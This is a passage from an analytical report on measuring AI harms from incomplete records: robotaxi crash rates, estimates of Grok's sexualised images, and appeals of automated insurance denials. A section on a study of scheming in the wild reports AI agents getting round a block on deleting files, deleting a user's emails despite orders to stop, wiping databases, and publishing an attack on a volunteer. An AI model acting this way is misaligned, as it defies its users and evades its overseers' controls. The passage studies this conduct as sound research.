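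Matching the lists would require identifying details that their holders usually keep confidential. The public dataset from *Whose Risks Count?* replaces the names of private individuals with placeholders, which protects victims but prevents an analyst from looking for them in hospital or court records. A health authority or regulator with access to the original names could match the lists more easily.

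No published study appears to use capture-recapture to estimate unrecorded AI harms. Theodoro mentions related uses, such as estimating how many security flaws an AI audit has missed. Another project estimated the number of wrongly labelled items in a dataset, but its intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count.

*Whose Risks Count?* comes closest to the necessary groundwork. It merged the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third public repository, AIAAIC, into a list of 9,001 incidents, but did not estimate how many incidents all three had missed. Its software kept two records separate whenever it was unclear whether they described the same incident. That rule is sensible for building a list, but in capture-recapture it would make the estimate too high. The paper also compared 1,901 of the incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported only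 33 of them, so the filings would make a very small second list.

Other projects combine sources in ways that lose the overlap between them, which capture-recapture needs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* pools child-related incidents from the same three databases and excludes duplicates, leaving 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* averages the AIID's count with three other data series without matching records. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would help only if each entry showed all the sources that had recorded it.

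Researchers have measured the overlap between lists of AI systems, rather than lists of harms. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) found 48 records in both Norway's inventory of public-sector AI and PSTW, a transnational collection. Its percentages imply that the inventory held about 179 records and PSTW about 65 Norwegian ones. The two-list formula would give a total of about 242 systems, 46 of them on neither list. If PSTW's compilers took some records from the national inventory, the true total would be higher.

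## Driverless-car crash reports: rates when mileage is known

Driverless cars in the United States are among the few AI systems for which outsiders have both a nearly complete record of harms and a measure of how much the systems are used. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes the miles its cars drive. An analyst can divide crashes by miles to get a crash rate, without estimating how many crashes went unreported. Waymo calculates that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Tesla reports crashes under the same rules but publishes less about its robotaxis, and estimates of their crash rate differ several-fold.

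### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), distinguishes automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, from Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes under a human's constant supervision. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

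| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
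| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2023 version changed the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). Until the 2025 version took effect, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. A company's count of reported crashes could therefore have fallen after June 2025 without any change in its driving.

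NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The reporting order doesn't require companies to give mileage. IIHS wants NHTSA to make companies disclose mileage, and Waymo supports the institute's recommendations, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

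A company that fails to report a crash risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and a driverless car's sensors detect collisions that a human driver might not report. The probability that an injury crash is recorded is therefore probably close to 1 for driverless cars. It is much lower for human drivers, so the human benchmark is the figure that needs correcting for missing records.

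### Calculating Waymo's crash rate

Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported vehicle collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a bump. Waymo therefore concentrates on more serious crashes, which are easier to identify in both its own reports and police records. Its published rates and percentages imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
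|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Tow-aways would be a worse measure of severity. Jang (2026) found, in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 791 crashes in which only the driverless company's car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies send a tow truck for any car that can't drive on by itself, even if the damage is slight.

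The expected number of human crashes depends heavily on location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo calculates these rates from local police records and traffic data, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage gives an overall benchmark of 3.77. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes.

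The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but would look twice as bad compared with one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

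Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. It does not make this correction for the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks.

Changing one choice at a time gives these results for injury crashes:

| Choice | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Waymo's method | 82% |
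| San Francisco benchmark halved | 76% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Human crashes counted instead of vehicles, at 1.8 vehicles per crash | 68% |
| Phoenix benchmark used for every city | 65% |
| San Francisco benchmark used for every city | 90% |

An analyst who skipped the correction, counted crashes instead of vehicles, and used the Phoenix benchmark everywhere would find a reduction of only 8%. Two of those choices are clear mistakes, but both are easy to make when using published national or city figures.

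Waymo's figure is a harm rate, not an error rate, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused. The human benchmark also includes such crashes, so the comparison is fair. At least 88 of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest for this type of crash, at 48%.

### What outsiders can recompute

Waymo publishes the NHTSA report numbers of the crashes it counts, its mileage by area, and the human crash and traffic data behind its benchmarks. Anyone can therefore check how it classified the crashes and repeat the arithmetic. But the mileage and most of the information in the crash reports come from Waymo. Its injury-crash rate is so far below the human benchmark that an error in the mileage could hardly explain the difference. If the cars had driven only half the stated distance, the rate would still be 64% lower, and the difference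 would disappear only if they had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

The serious-injury figure is more sensitive to small changes in the crash count. Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

IIHS made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Counting only random variation in those 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction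 was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The 68% reduction may be too low, because many people don't report crashes even when they should. If human drivers reported only half of the crashes that met the researchers' standard, the true reduction would be 84%. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo now reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, so both can be right. IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage because no other company provided any.

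Jang compares types of crashes instead of using mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that one ran into them (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers the two numbers are equal. If being hit from behind depends mainly on how much a car is on the road, the number of these hits can be used in place of mileage. The method would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and so caused more of the hits. Without the dominant operator the figure is 14 per 100, but the interval, 0 to 45, is too wide to show much about smaller companies.

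Driverless crashes are difficult to identify because companies record them differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, whereas Cruise, a robotaxi company that closed in 2024, entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021–24 reports for "None" finds 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

### Slow roads and empty cars

Some researchers are not convinced by Waymo's results. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo mostly drove on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The article appeared six months before the IIHS study. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, which partly addresses Liu's point about speed but also means the 82% figure does not apply to freeway driving.

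Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes of occupied driverless cars but in only 28% of all driverless-car crashes. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries at the higher rate, its reduction would be about 72% instead of 82%. This adjustment is rough, because trips with passengers may take different routes or run at different times. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by the same 82%.

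Waymo's bodily-injury claim rate is still much lower when the comparison is limited to newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo took part. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for the latest models.

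### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in mid-2025 with safety monitors in the cars and began removing them in January 2026. It withheld the written accounts of its crashes until May 2026, when it released all 17, as reported in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*. In two of the crashes, a remote employee was driving the car.

Early estimates relied on small samples and very different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles and put this at eight times the human rate.

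| Human benchmark | Expected crashes in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| One crash per 500,000 miles, used by Fortune | 1.6 | 8.8 times |
| 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the national police figure | 2.6 | 5.3 times |
| One crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported ones | 4 | 3.5 times |

The last benchmark comes from Carscoops. None of the three matches the crashes that Tesla has to report, which include some minor bumps.

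*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a post on the blog Motorhead (2026), counted 24 crashes without a safety monitor in nearly two million miles through September. That is about 12 per million miles, or 3.6 times the national rate of police-reported crashes. If only 22% of them were serious enough for a police report, as IIHS found for earlier driverless crashes, the rate would be 2.6 per million, slightly below the human rate. The true share could be higher, because Tesla's crashes happened after NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents. Human drivers in Austin may also crash more or less often than the national average.

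Tesla's crash rate seems to have fallen as its monthly crash count rose. Motorhead describes a surge from three crashes a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also driving much more. On 22 July, Tesla said it had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If six to nine of the crashes had happened by then, the rate was 16 to 24 per million miles up to that date and 9 to 11 per million over the next 1.6 million miles. These crash numbers are small, and the two mileage figures may not cover exactly the same driving.

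In *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, Alvarez (2026) points out that a human driver had hit a stationary Tesla in both incidents reported for mid-June to mid-July. Excluding such crashes would be fair only if the benchmark also excluded those in which a human driver was blameless. Remote driving is another complication. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving, and Tesla had reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. Two of the five reports mentioned the remote driver only in the written account, so outsiders could not have known about the remote driving in those crashes while Tesla was withholding the accounts.

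Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes involving Tesla's newer Cybercab in the two months after launch. Without the mileage, that count can't be turned into a rate.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla publishes far more mileage for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that its owners have to supervise. Electrek reports Tesla's claim of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD. How impressive this is depends on the comparison, for which Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the figures:

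| Compared with | Miles per major collision | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 88% |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 84% |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 58% |

Tesla's *Article 39* gives a range of 40% to 69% for the last comparison, depending on road type. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old and that the Teslas without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, date from before 2014. The comparison with similar Teslas is therefore the most informative, but drivers still choose when to switch FSD on, and their supervision prevents some crashes.

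In a letter to NHTSA released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators drew on a Reuters investigation to criticise Tesla's method. Tesla counts its own crashes by airbag deployments but takes the US average from crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them less severe. It also counts a crash only if FSD was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. A crash ten seconds after a driver takes over from FSD therefore goes into NHTSA's data but not Tesla's. Tesla says the tow-away data were the closest match to its major collisions, and accepts that its assumptions could bias the US average in either direction.

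The federal reports allow a rough check on Tesla's own rate. Motorhead found 950 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments between January and September 2026. Early in the year, Tesla owners drove more than 20 million miles a day with FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada. At that pace, they would have driven about 5.5 billion miles in nine months. That works out to one such crash per 5.7 million miles, close to Tesla's figure of 5.3 million. The crash count may include Tesla's older Autopilot system, and daily mileage probably changed during the year. Still, the agreement suggests that the choice of benchmark matters more than the five-second window. Both sets of figures could be missing crashes, because Tesla may never learn of a crash that destroys the car's communications.

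Tesla has disclosed its robotaxi crash narratives, but the dispute over driver assistance continues. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson still questioned how much the public could learn from redacted federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

### Why deaths need so many miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a car with none may not have driven far enough to show that it is safe. If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so

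95% upper limit on the rate after no events = 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied it to driverless cars. The US then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show a lower rate.

The rule also applies to the three areas where Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes because it has had none:

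| Area | Miles driven | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's true crash rate in Los Angeles is very likely at least 70% below the human rate, but in Atlanta its cars could still be more dangerous than human drivers. Tesla's 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" are even weaker evidence of safety, since the upper limit on the true rate is 7.9 incidents per million miles, more than twice the national rate of police-reported crashes.

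Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles. In the first 127 million, they were involved in two fatal crashes, though Zipper writes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this death rate was higher than that of human drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. But two crashes are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the human rate of 1.25 deaths is well within that range. The calculation also compares crashes involving a Waymo with deaths per mile for all traffic, although a single death may involve several vehicles.

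If there were still only two fatal crashes after 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09. Waymo would need to drive about 578 million miles with no more than two fatal crashes to bring the limit below that figure. The company says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Koopman as saying a billion miles are needed.

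We can't infer the reduction in fatal crashes from the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes. The serious-injury category includes deaths, so Waymo's three crashes in that category should include both fatal ones. Fatal crashes may make up an unusually large share of Waymo's serious crashes, but three cases are far too few to tell.

Software updates make the problem harder, because most of the mileage comes from older versions. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a new version would need more than 16 months to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash.

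## Sampling AI outputs that are posted in public

An analyst can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company publishes its mileage. When an AI system posts its outputs in public, outsiders can count the harmless ones as well as the harmful ones, so they don't need usage figures from the operator. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where anyone can ask it in a public reply to create or alter an image. It posts the result in the same thread, so researchers can draw a random sample of these posts. Most conversations with AI systems are private, however, and outsiders see only the ones that users choose to post, often because something alarming happened.

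### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The counts and totals below come from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the intervals follow from the sample size.

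| | Images in sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97–3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000–28,000 |

The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the sexualised images, this is 0.34 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 64.3% to 65.6%. The count of children is much less certain in relative terms, because chance could move a count of 101 by about 20 in either direction. Both intervals assume the Center classified every image correctly and knew the total number of images.

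The Center counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at the users' requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total includes images of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. heise online's *Analyses* calls all of these images "sexualized deepfakes", which goes further than the data allow. The 65% is a share of the images Grok posted, so it does not show how often Grok refused a request.

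The date of sampling also matters, because harmful posts tend to disappear. By 15 January, only 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X. A researcher looking for the same 20,000 posts that day would have found about 29 such images instead of 101.

### Why other estimates were lower

The New York Times and the nonprofit AI Forensics also analysed Grok's images from about the same time. The Times published its results in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), and AI Forensics published a report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026).

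| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of the images | 29 December–8 January | 1–7 January | 25 December–1 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |

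The Times applied its 41% to 4.4 million images posted between 31 December and 8 January, which gives 1.8 million. It also counted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. The two extra days in the Center's period can therefore explain why its total was 4.6 million instead of 4.4 million, but not why its share was 65% instead of 41%. Even if all 311,762 images had been sexualised and posted in those two days, leaving them out would lower the Center's share only to about 62%.

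Part of the gap is because the Times counted only women. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same share of the Center's sexualised images showed women, about 53% of all images were sexualised images of women. The remaining 12 points probably come from different criteria for what is sexual. The Center included any photorealistic picture of someone in swimwear, whereas the Times used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual. The Times called its estimate conservative.

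The Times' sample was 26 times as large as the Center's, but this does little to settle the question because the choice of definition changes the result by ten percentage points or more, while a random sample of 525,000 would have a margin of error of only about 0.1 points. The article also does not explain how the Times selected its images.

Estimates for children differ even more. Bouchaud used a model to find the 2% of images with people who seemed to be 18 or younger, checked those by hand, and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's figure. The gap is too large to be chance. However, most of the period Bouchaud studied came before the surge in requests on 31 December, and the Center also counted sexual poses and fluids.

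### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each image in its sample was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the people in it looked, and then checked by hand only the images the model had classed as showing children. However, a spokesperson for the Center described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

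The effect of a classifier's mistakes depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other images that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged images are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

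If the classifier found every true case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other images (a specificity of 99.9%), correcting for this error would lower the share of sexualised images in general from 64.98% to 64.94%. For children, the same error rate would produce about 20 false alarms among the 19,900 other images, or about a fifth of the 101 flagged. The estimated total would fall from about 23,300 to 18,700. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, false alarms could account for nearly all of the 101.

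The manual check protects the figure for children from this problem, as long as the reviewers judged ages correctly. It can't recover images that the classifier missed. If the classifier found only 80% of the sexualised images of children, the sample would have contained about 126 of them and the total would be about 29,000. The Center counted cartoon images of children separately and estimated that there were about 9,900.

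For the 65% figure, Red Hot Cyber gives neither sensitivity nor specificity but an F1 score of 95%, which combines misses and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × correctly flagged ÷ (all flagged + all true cases)

Many pairs of sensitivity and specificity give the same F1 score. If the score applies to the sexualised label and to images like those in the sample, these three pairs all fit both the 95% and the measured share:

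| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 59% | 2.7 million |
| 95% | 90% | 65% | 3.0 million |
| 90.5% | 100% | 72% | 3.3 million |

The first and last rows are the extremes, because the number of correctly flagged images can't exceed either the number flagged or the number of true cases. Classification therefore adds about ten times as much uncertainty as sampling. Bouchaud checked the AI Forensics classifier by examining 100 images, which confirmed its shares. But a share of about half in 100 images has a margin of error of ten percentage points, so this check could have caught only large mistakes.

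### Grok after the restrictions

X limited Grok's image creation to paying users around 8 January, and on 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. Outsiders could see the effect in Grok's public images. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. But some of the abuse may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which could still produce far more explicit images in private, where nobody outside the company can sample them.

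Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured a narrower kind of harm between 19 February and 27 March. They counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. They collected about two million conversations, of which 50,041 contained a Grok image they could analyse. A model flagged 2,643 of these (5.3%). One of the researchers' annotators then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

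The model wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the other conversations, but because true cases were rare, these errors inflated the measured share by nearly three-quarters.

Missed cases are harder to rule out. Fontana and colleagues tested the model on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not. They found a sensitivity of about 98% for each of its two labels, the request and Grok's compliance, which means roughly one miss per label. But in the full data, unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by 18 to 1. If one in 100 of the 47,398 unflagged conversations was a true case, the model missed about 470. The true share would then be about 4%, and the sensitivity only about 76%. One miss in 100 is also compatible with between about a dozen and 2,600 missed cases in the full data.

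Deleted images add further uncertainty. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, which X or the users may have removed because they were abusive. The share of true cases in all 51,477 conversations ranges from 3.0% if none of these were true cases to 5.8% if all of them were.

The sample was only approximately random. Ten research accounts visited Grok's replies page at random times, and each visit returned about 20 recent conversations, however busy Grok was. Conversations from busy periods were therefore less likely to be selected. The cases were also not independent, since nine users were responsible for 309 of the 1,526.

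The 3% can't be compared directly with the Center's 65%, because it excludes pictures of invented people and pictures that nobody had asked Grok to sexualise. It still shows that the abuse continued after X introduced its restrictions.

Even public posts can be hard for researchers to collect. X declined Fontana and colleagues' request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the researchers acknowledge that their workaround probably broke the platform's rules. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its earlier collection of X data. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

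### Conversations that users choose to post

Outsiders cannot sample private conversations directly, so Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected screenshots and shared chat links that people had posted on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its user or developer does not want. They also included related behaviour that was only unwanted or only covert. In one case, an AI agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. Incident collections based on news reports miss most such cases, because few of these cases injure anyone.

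| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts with an AI term, a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and an image or chat link | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The researchers told the first model to keep any post that might be relevant, and the second to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 means the post has clear evidence of unwanted or covert behaviour and an ordinary error is a less likely explanation, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. None scored 9, and only one scored 8, in which an agent had published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

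Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. After a correction for chance, Claude's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.70 between the two human reviewers. This suggests Claude applied the scale about as consistently as a person would. But 52 posts are far too few to measure a small false-positive rate, and even a small rate matters because fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored at least 5. If Claude wrongly gave such a score to 0.25% of posts, about 460 of the 895 posts that scored at least 5 would be false alarms. The researchers read the highest-scoring and most unusual cases themselves, but not all 698.

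Removing duplicates was also difficult. One event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails despite orders to stop, appeared in 112 posts, and the researchers correctly counted it once. But they split a group of five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. By their own descriptions, two of those posts concern the deletion of the same kind of company database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, before the study period began. The number 698 is therefore not a secure lower bound, though the best-documented cases show that such behaviour happens outside laboratories.

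### Why 698 out of 183,420 is not a rate of misbehaviour

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but this is not the share of AI conversations that involve scheming, because the 183,420 posts had already passed a search for alarming words and a screening for suspicious behaviour. The denominator leaves out the millions of conversations in which nothing unusual happened, because hardly anyone posts them with words like "sabotage" or "terrifying".

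The result also depends on how strict the first screening was. If the screening model had let through twice as many irrelevant posts, the figure would have been half as large, even if AI systems had behaved the same. Dividing by all 3.4 million collected posts gives 0.02%. None of these figures is an upper or lower limit on the true rate, because none uses the actual exposure.

The numerator is also incomplete, because it includes an incident only if the user notices the behaviour, has an X account, is free to share a screenshot, and describes it in words that match the search. Employees often can't post their company's code, and people who use chatbots for health or schoolwork may not recognise the behaviour. Users also can't post about deception they don't detect. If models became better at hiding what they do, posted incidents could fall while actual incidents rose.

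### What the rise in incidents could mean

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since counts of this size give a 95% interval of roughly 3.8 to 6.4 for the ratio. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also checked whether people were simply posting more about AI:

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
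|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The number of incidents per screened post nearly tripled. In a regression over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month. After the researchers controlled for both kinds of posts, the growth was still about 27% a month.

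These checks make it unlikely that a general rise in alarm about AI explains the whole increase. But they do not account for how many people were using AI agents, which can delete files or change settings in ways that a chatbot can't. Several new agent tools came out during the study, including the open-source framework OpenClaw. If the number of users tripled and each user became 1.6 times as likely to post a suspicious incident, that would produce almost the whole rise without agents misbehaving more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise.

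A comparison with ordinary errors would help separate these explanations. People who run more agents should also post more screenshots of agents making mundane mistakes. If those posts had also risen about fivefold, wider use and more frequent posting would be the likely cause. If they had only doubled, a change in the agents' behaviour would be more plausible, unless scheming had become more fashionable to post about. Claude already labelled posts that showed mundane errors during scoring, so the researchers may have much of the data for this test.

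Monthly counts of agent tasks would measure exposure directly. A developer could estimate the recording probability by scoring a random sample of its own agents' sessions on the same scale and comparing the result with the incidents users posted about those agents. Repeating this a few months later would show whether users had become more likely to post.

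## Appeals, reversals and follow-up checks of automated decisions

Unlike a posted screenshot, an appeal gives outsiders a second ruling on whether the decision was wrong. But people choose whether to appeal, just as they choose what to post, so appeal results don't directly show how often a system errs.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group concerns nH Predict, a model that predicts how much nursing or rehabilitation patients need after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the model in place of doctors to refuse care or cut it short, and knew that it had a "90% error rate". They support this figure by alleging that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but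 they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

If both figures were right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the 90% reversal rate on appeal would be consistent with anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of all denials being wrong.

### What appeals reveal about the other cases

Suppose patients appeal a share a of all denials and win a share o of those appeals. If reviewers always decide correctly, the successful appeals were errors and the failed ones were not. The denials that nobody appealed have an unknown error rate u, so

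error rate among denials = a × o + (1 − a) × u

Since u must be between 0 and 1, the error rate lies between a × o and a × o + (1 − a). The width of this range is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher success rate moves the range up but doesn't make it narrower. The range also doesn't cover wrong approvals, which patients have no reason to appeal.

In June 2024, patients and their care providers appealed 18% of denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities and won 95% of those appeals. The figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review of 19 insurers by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). By the formula, between 17.1% and 99.1% of these denials were wrong.

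This range narrows if we assume that the denials nobody appealed were wrong no more often than the appealed ones. Then u is at most o, and the upper limit falls from 99.1% to 95%. The assumption is plausible if doctors mostly contest denials that they think break the rules. It would be false if the patients with the strongest cases were too ill to appeal, as the lawsuit suggests.

A more precise assumption is that wrongly denied patients are r times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones. Among appealed denials, the ratio of wrong to right is o to 1 − o. Dividing that ratio by r gives the ratio among all denials, so

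error rate among denials = o ÷ (o + r × (1 − o))

For the nursing-facility denials, this gives:

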